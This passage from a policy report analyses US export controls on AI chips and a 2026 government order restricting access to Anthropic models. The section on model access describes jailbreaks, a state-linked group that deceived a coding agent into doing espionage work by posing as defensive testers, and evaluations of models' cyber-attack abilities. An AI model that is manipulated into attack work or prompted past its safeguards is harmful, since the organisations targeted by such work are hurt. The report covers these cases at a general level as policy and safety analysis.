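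In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that sorted more than 100 countries into tiers. A customer could receive about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May, but two days earlier the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Chipmakers had complained that the tiers would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, and the European Commission objected that the rule made some EU members second-class customers. The Trump administration promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

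Policy on sales to China changed even faster. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip that was then one generation behind Nvidia's best. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the country, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

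On 31 May 2026 the government began closing gaps by issuing guidance to enforce the licence requirement for overseas units of Chinese companies. The 2023 rules had formally covered these units, but investingLive (2026) reports that the decision not to enforce the worldwide rule had left a loophole. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips might have passed through it in a year.

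The replacement rule took effect on 19 November. It restricted rented chips, added a licence requirement for five countries, and made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. BIS also announced that the 2023 rules had always forbidden some rentals. Under its reading, a chip sold to a foreign data centre was "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of the centre's compute.

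A court may reject that claim. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court that agreed could end the control on rentals in a day, much as the encryption cases of the 1990s threatened to end the controls on encryption.

### Smuggled chips

American prosecutors have brought about six cases over chip smuggling, according to GZERO Media. In the largest, from March 2026, they charged three people connected with the Californian server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relays Bloomberg's reporting on the alleged scheme, in which Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI data centres in Thailand, and the servers went to China instead. To deceive inspectors, the defendants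 allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers from real servers and put the stickers on dummies.

Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre space for so many machines. Nvidia replies that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a warning sign. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

GZERO values the diverted servers at $510 million instead of $2.5 billion, perhaps because the smaller figure covers only part of the sales. In August, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million, or $540,000 each. If every server cost that much and held eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 37,000 chips and $510 million about 7,500. Adding the Taiwanese case and two American cases, worth $160 million and $300 million, brings the total to between 15,000 and 44,000 chips.

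This counts only what officials discovered and prosecutors can describe, so the true number is probably larger. Bloomberg instead looked for places where smuggled chips might go, and found plans for dozens of data centres in western China with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. The plans don't show that any chips arrived, but unnamed US officials told Bloomberg they now believe China has smuggled at least that many.

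Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may have been a larger channel, though the allegations against it are unproven. It joined Nvidia's partner programme in 2023 and named China's Alibaba as one of its main partners. American investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China, and some of its servers allegedly reached a technology company in Shanghai. Singapore is investigating whether it made false declarations about its purchases. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, the authorities there questioned a former Megaspeed executive but did not find enough evidence to charge her. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

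The law partly explains the delay. Before the November rule, buying the chips in Singapore did not require a licence, and apparently neither did renting them to Chinese customers. Investigators therefore had to show that particular servers had gone to China or to a forbidden buyer.

These prosecutions raise the smuggler's break-even price more by increasing the penalty than by increasing the chance of interception, because most came after the chips had arrived. Chinese universities and research institutes were still openly recording purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in November 2026, according to GZERO.

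### Rented chips

Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China. By the mid-2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That share covers all kinds of computing, so it doesn't show how many AI chips the companies use.

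A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives some idea of how much Chinese companies rented in 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, so the loss would be 10 to 14 percent of a year's revenue at that rate. The forecast may overstate the rentals, because some of the affected buyers have no Chinese customers and it covers 2027 rather than 2026. Even so, the forecast loss is about five times what Nvidia would earn in a year from licensed sales to China if every quarter matched its best recent one, $2.4 billion.

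The new rule allows some renting of chips. Ten unconnected centres abroad, each just below the threshold, could together supply more than 7,500 H200s, and National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover chips inside the United States because they have not been exported. Because the rule counts linked centres together, it restricts training large models more effectively than running finished ones, which separate centres can do on their own. Holland & Knight adds that systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the parties report them.

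It is much easier to end a rental contract than to recover a smuggled server. If the rule works, the controls could regain within months the effect they lost through renting.

### Licensed chips: approved, shipped and delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the licences that the Commerce Department had granted since Trump's announcement. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the department approved 879,000. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 of the about 950,000 it had requested, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links, but Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*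 reports that only Tencent was on it when the Commerce Department signed their licences.

Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says that sellers had delivered none by May. It also says that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China. If each cost $30,000, that was about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number approved. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

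China itself was the main obstacle. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large imports, wanting companies to use Chinese chips. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the number is too high.

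China had treated the H20 similarly. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) says Nvidia reportedly halted H20 production after the Chinese government banned the chip over security risks. Washington had allowed the chip again shortly before.

### Chinese chips and the machines that make them

The White House approved H200 sales partly because officials thought Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, was catching up. According to press reports quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

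The Huawei system links 384 chips and the Nvidia system 72, so if the two perform equally, each Huawei chip does about a fifth of the work of an Nvidia chip. Huawei also needs more electricity, networking and factory capacity for the same result. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, argued that the 910C improved because Huawei used shell companies to illegally obtain components from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories.

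Forecasts of Chinese output differ by a factor of five or more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tested what he called very aggressive assumptions, with Huawei making 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. According to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, his 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate, and he concluded that Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. Sabah's *Nvidia, Çin'deki gelir kaybını telafi edemedi* (2026) quotes a less dismissive view from Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who said in February 2026 that Chinese rivals had grown stronger and could change the industry's structure in the long run.

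How fast China can increase chip output depends on machines from a few foreign firms, chiefly ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and several American companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments also restrict exports, but still allow sales of many older machines. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. American lawmakers complain that Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and then move it to more advanced ones. The proposed Match Act would therefore apply controls to named companies and their affiliates, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, instead of to individual factories. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. After that, the United States would itself control their companies' sales through its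 direct-product rule. This would test the supplier coalition, because the Dutch and Japanese governments would lose control of a policy that costs their firms money.

### China's control of rare earths

China can also make the controls harder to maintain by restricting its own exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, motors and precision machinery. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That July Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, linked the return of H20 sales to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. In October China announced a wider rule that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths, then suspended it for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping.

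In November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry answered the rule on rented chips by promising countermeasures, without saying what they would be.

Retaliation can persuade the controlling government to drop a control that still works, although retaliation itself doesn't add to China's chip supply and so doesn't change the leakage rate. This may happen quickly, because a car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while the benefit of a chip control takes years to appear.

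### How much compute China gets

No one publishes a count of China's AI chips, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. The table shows the processing capacity China gains in about a year, in thousands of H200 equivalents. A B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, counts as 2.27 H200s based on its rated performance. A Huawei chip counts as 0.43 because the White House found that 384 of them match 72 B200s.

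| Source | Controls work well | Middle case | Controls work badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 170 | 430 | 850 |
| Smuggled chips | 15 | 115 | 260 |
| Licensed chips | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Rented chips | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
| **Total with controls** | **435** | **1,125** | **3,190** |
| **Total without controls** | **3,580** | **3,010** | **2,440** |
| **Leakage rate** | **12%** | **37%** | **131%** |

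The figures for Chinese production range from 400,000 to 2 million chips, with a middle figure of 1 million. The highest figure for smuggling assumes that all 115,000 chips in Bloomberg's estimate were B200s. It is probably too high for a single year, because the chips may have arrived over several. The lowest figure for renting is based on reading "hundreds of thousands" as 200,000. The highest is the lower end of Jefferies' forecast divided by an assumed $50,000 for each B200 and its share of the server. The middle figure of 500,000 is a guess.

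The table's estimates of what China would have bought without controls are based on a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion in 2025 and would grow by 50 percent a year. The three cases use $75 billion, $62.5 billion and $50 billion at the same price per chip. Huang had an interest in giving a large number, but the licence applications also suggest high demand. Companies asked for 3.4 million chips in half a year, though they may have asked for more than they needed if they expected their requests to be cut. The totals also include 170,000 for Chinese-made chips, on the assumption that Huawei would have sold fewer if Nvidia had been free to compete.

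A leakage rate above 100 percent would mean that the controls had left China with more compute than it would have had without them. This is unlikely, because every unfavourable assumption would have to be true at once. If the other assumptions stay at their middle values, moving the estimate for rented chips from its lowest to its highest value raises the leakage rate from 27 to 87 percent. The same change raises it from 29 to 51 percent for Chinese production and from 34 to 42 percent for smuggling. The effect of the controls therefore probably depends much more on renting than on smuggling, which has produced the criminal cases and the headlines.

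Two decisions could quickly change the leakage rate in the middle case. It would fall to 21 percent if the November rule ended all renting, and rise to 57 percent if renting continued and Beijing released 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong.

At a steady leakage rate of 37 percent, China needs about two years and eight months to get the chips it could have bought in one year without controls. But a company that needs a tenth of that amount, still some 300,000 H200s, waits only about two months longer than it would have without controls, if it gets all the chips that leak through. The controls therefore limit how many people can use Chinese AI systems more than they prevent a single large training run.

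These figures also leave out memory and software, which can matter as much as processing speed, and they cover only a year's additions, not the chips China already has.

### Does the lead come from the controls?

Supporters of the controls argue that total computing power decides progress in AI and that China can't make enough of it. At its latest quarterly rate and the same assumed price, Nvidia sells the equivalent of nearly 20 million H200s a year. In the table, China gains between 2 and 16 percent of that amount. Supporters add that China's best domestic chips relied on foreign components and that its companies applied for millions of American chips, neither of which suggests that it has a good substitute. Moolenaar has proposed a moving limit, set just above what China can manufacture in quantity, so that American sales would never give it chips much better than those it could make itself.

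This is a strong argument that the lead exists but a weaker one that the controls produce it, because without them China would still have gained only 12 to 18 percent of the same amount. In the middle case, the controls reduce China's share from about 15 percent to 6 percent. That effect is large, but most of the American lead would remain without the controls.

Opponents say the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang argues Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them, while a ban forces Chinese firms to improve and eventually compete abroad. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar case for selling the H200. Matt Pottinger, a former national security official, called it a "fantasy" to think such sales would discourage Huawei, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from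 lawmakers*.

China's behaviour in 2026 supports Pottinger on this point. It could have bought several hundred thousand H200s, but it kept most of them out to protect its own manufacturers. Selling more chips may therefore do little now to slow China's switch to domestic ones. The controls may still have helped start that switch, since a government that has lost access to a product twice has good reason not to depend on it again.

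The commercial loss has also been small so far. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in a year while licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of it, and Kress said that demand from other customers was strong enough for the November rule to have no effect on revenue. A lost Chinese order costs Nvidia little when it can sell every chip it makes. Many of the chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia were also Nvidia's, so it still earned money from a market that Huang described as effectively closed. The loss could become serious later if supply catches up with demand and Huawei has by then paid for its designs and factories. As with European satellite makers, lifting the controls at that point might not win customers back from Huawei.

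### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Until 2026 American officials had few ways to find a chip after it left the country. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) put BIS's annual budget at $235 million, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in five hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that BIS or private auditors could introduce within about a year. It rates checks of shipping documents as weak because smugglers can forge them. Visits to data centres work well but are expensive, and inspectors would have to test whether the machines run, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. An auditor could also require a customer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice.

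The cheapest effective way to check a chip's location may be to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

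A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster, so a distant chip can't pass as a nearby one unless someone has extracted its key. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may be busy. The method also can't be used to check a chip that is still in a warehouse, or to identify who is renting one that is where it should be.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required companies to verify and report diversion but didn't force them to install location tracking. The version before Congress in December is apparently stricter. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the Commerce Department would have to require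 a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad.

By 4 December the leaders of both parties and the relevant committees had agreed to attach the act, together with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had not released the final text, and Congress had not voted. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier draft in which it was permanent.

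The three bills owe much of their progress to a chance event. In late October the press reported that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned and returned within two weeks, and lawmakers who had failed to pass a milder bill a year earlier found support in both parties. As in the Toshiba affair, the leakage had been known for years, but action gained powerful backing only after a public scandal. On 30 November Nvidia, which had opposed compulsory tracking, said it would require some foreign data centres to use its own tracking software.

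### Erosion, collapse and repair

| Change | In law | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips designed to fit under the 2022 threshold | None for a year | Erosion |
| Rules of October 2023 | Repair | Partial repair, then erosion through smuggling and renting |
| Worldwide rule dropped, May 2025 | Sudden end | Nothing lost at once, but renting kept growing |
| H20 blocked and allowed again, 2025 | Repair, then reversal | Limited by China's own ban |
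| H200 opening, from December 2025 | Sudden relaxation | Small, because few chips arrived |
| Guidance and rule of May and November 2026 | Repair | Possibly large, but too recent to measure |

None of these changes meets the definition of a collapse in effect, which requires the controls to lose half of their remaining effect. The H200 opening came closest. If all 879,000 approved chips had reached China within the year, the leakage rate in the middle case would have risen from 37 to 64 percent, and the controls would have lost a little over two-fifths of their remaining effect. If the Commerce Department had approved all 3.4 million chips and China had let them in, the controls would have had no effect left.

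Governments have reversed their own export controls before, as with the pipeline sanctions of 1982, CoCom's exceptions during détente and the supercomputer threshold of 2002. Diplomacy contributed to the first two reversals and industry's advice to the third. Both contributed to the H200 decision, which followed a summit and months of lobbying by the manufacturer. Unlike in the earlier cases, the target country turned away most of the goods, and the same administration began tightening related rules within six months.

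The "survival and return" that Guardiancich studied in pension reform is the closest match among theories of institutional change. It fits the restrictions on Southeast Asia best, because the Trump administration dropped the worldwide rule and then wrote a narrower one after seeing where the chips went.

A forecast based on leakage would have missed all of these reversals, because none followed from a steady trend in how many chips China was getting. They depended on a few people in Washington and Beijing who could change a licensing or import policy within days. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, a president will have to persuade Congress before opening sales of Blackwell-class chips while the ban lasts.

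## Restricted access to AI models

Controls on chips limit how much AI a country can train and run. Restrictions on finished models usually aim more narrowly to keep particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, away from people who would misuse them. AI companies impose most of these restrictions on their own customers. In June 2026 the US government also imposed one, which lasted 18 days.

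### Ways to withhold a model

To restrict access to a model, its developer first has to keep the weights secret. This protection could end if a thief or a disloyal employee took a copy, or if the developer decided to publish the weights.

The developer can also limit a model to users it has vetted. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did this in the spring of 2026 with a preview of Mythos, which it said had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Vetting fails when an approved user shares its access, loses control of an account or has lied about itself. It also protects less as the list of users grows. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after giving only a handful of organisations access to the model. The company kept back the less guarded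 version, and that September only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The public version, Fable 5, depends on refusing dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trains the model to decline some requests, and separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

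A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it works only on requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had found any universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, though it expects people to find some eventually.

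Users can also lie about what they are doing. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state convinced Anthropic's coding agent that the group was carrying out defensive tests (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The group used the agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Software defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a filter strict enough to stop every such deception would also block a lot of legitimate work.

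A government can require a licence before foreigners use a model, but this works only if the developer can tell who is foreign. Buyers can hide that they are foreign by using a false identity or a local intermediary. A court may also rule that the government lacks the power to require a licence, and the requirement achieves little if a comparable model is available elsewhere.

### The order on Mythos and Fable

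On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Compliance Week reports that it told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the agencies up to 30 days of access to a model. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

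On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those it employed. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

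The reported trigger was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

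The order covered all foreigners, and the government did not publish it or the reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence, but usually for sales to particular buyers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that either clearly covers the use of a model over the internet. BIS's long-standing advice on remote use suggested that they don't, as did the remote-access bill still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada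 sued to overturn the order. The order's withdrawal may have made the case moot, as a change of regulations did in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case.

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The order lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for almost 19. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds it up to roughly three.

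The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says these include giving officials earlier access to important new models, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and compute for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and it passes blocked requests to an older model.

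### Can a control fail by being too broad?

Whether the order failed depends on what the government wanted from it, which outsiders have to infer.

If the order was meant to keep foreigners from using these two models, it worked completely while it lasted, though Americans lost access too.

If the order was meant to keep foreigners from doing what the Amazon report described, it may have achieved almost nothing. Anthropic says it tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that they found the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tested could also produce the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and the government published no evidence of its own. But if the result is right, this was an extreme case of foreign availability.

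The government may also have wanted to force a repair. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible. The order achieved that aim in under three weeks. Its breadth probably helped, because a company that has lost every customer for its best product has good reason to settle quickly.

The order was therefore badly targeted, but it didn't erode or collapse. It still had its full effect when the government withdrew it, so its end looks more like a retirement. The bad targeting mattered mainly because it made the order hard to keep in place. Each day it was in force, American businesses went without a leading model, and under Schelling's test a control has to weaken the target enough to justify such a loss.

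The exemption of 26 June suggests that a more durable order would depend on developers knowing who their users are. Officials could readmit Mythos users selectively because Anthropic already knew who they were, but it had no comparable list of Fable's public users. A licence for foreign users therefore requires vetting. If developers start checking all their customers' identities, a government could write a narrower order and keep it in force for longer. It might also issue such orders more often. The Council on Foreign Relations blames officials' improvised use of export controls on the lack of a proper AI law.

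A short suspension can also do lasting damage by encouraging customers to find other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning, and that the French president said Europe could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare this with GPS, saying that Europe and China built their own satellite systems because the United States might deny them the signal. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the order pushed European and Asian customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

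Customers already had a financial reason to switch. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from V4 Pro, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. But V4 Pro was also weaker, and a business that needs the best model can't easily replace it.

### How the capability spreads anyway

Another developer can reach the same capability independently. It needs chips, data and skilled people, but knowing that the capability is possible saves it some wasted effort. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, as Britain's textile workers did.

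A developer can also use distillation, which means asking a stronger model a great many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This requires access only to the service, not to the weights, so vetting users and limiting their use can slow it down. However, the weaker model learns only from what the stronger one produces. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the Chinese model Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at attacking software. One possible reason is that models trained to refuse such requests provide few examples to learn from.

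Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so its rivals might not know that the restriction had failed.

Publication spreads a capability furthest, because anyone can then download the weights and remove most of the training that makes the model refuse requests.

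### How far open-weight models lag behind

The usual measure of the lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 the group estimated that the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier estimate of its was three months.

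The average gap in scores was eight points. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so a gap in points doesn't convert directly into a lag in months. Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 more than three months before that. A small error in Kimi's score could therefore change its estimated lag by months.

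The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

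GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. It got about as far in the simulated attack as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI has less confidence in the second comparison because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. A model may also stop partway because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

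These tests probably understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance. When AISI made the estimate, no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026 and which made some of the largest jumps it has seen. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November, but AISI warns that its results don't predict this.

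### The test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed reports that it later published them under a custom licence. In the meantime, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and, on 23 July, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

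The institutes used the same simulated network attack and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The Decoder reports the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models.

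| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But the one success shows that the model can complete such an attack, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

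The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what they can do rather than what the public could get from them. Even a weaker open-weight model may be more useful to someone whose requests those safeguards would block.

AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so the score is less certain than other models' scores. The simulated network in the tests also had no defenders or alarms, and it had a route deliberately left open for an attacker. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

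### How fast training gets cheaper

Even without distillation or theft, more developers can afford to reproduce a capability as training gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of g each year. The time until it has fallen a hundredfold, say from $1 billion to $10 million, is

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
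|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Pilz and colleagues give figures that support the lowest rate. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a tenth of its training cost, which implies a fall of about threefold a year.

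Estimates of how fast the cost of a given AI capability falls differ partly because some leave out hardware improvements, which makes them lower. One study cited by Pilz and colleagues found that better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction per year. AI chips also doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and combining the two gives a 3.6-fold reduction in cost per year. Estimates also depend on the period studied. Another study cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the computation needed to match an early image model fell by 97.7 percent from 2012 to 2019, which is only a 1.7-fold reduction per year.

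Estimates based on developers who are catching up can be much higher. These developers can copy published methods, use better data and distil other companies' models, while the leader had to pay for its failed experiments. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored nearly as well on Epoch AI's index, with about an eleventh of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. At face value, that is an efficiency gain of more than 100 times a year. But Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and one pair of models is a poor basis for a trend.

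The rate also affects how long the chip controls delay China. In the middle case, the controls cut China's yearly gain in compute by a factor of 2.7. If its largest training run shrank by the same factor, better methods would make up for the loss in about 11 months at a gain of 3 times a year, 7 months at 6 times and 3 months at 60 times. The largest Chinese companies could shorten the delay by putting more of their chips into a single run. The delay would be longer if part of the gain came from cheaper chips that China can't buy.

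### Leaders gain from efficiency too

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer, including those already in the lead, gets better performance from the same budget.

They illustrate this with three developers: a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a new capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has a much better model.

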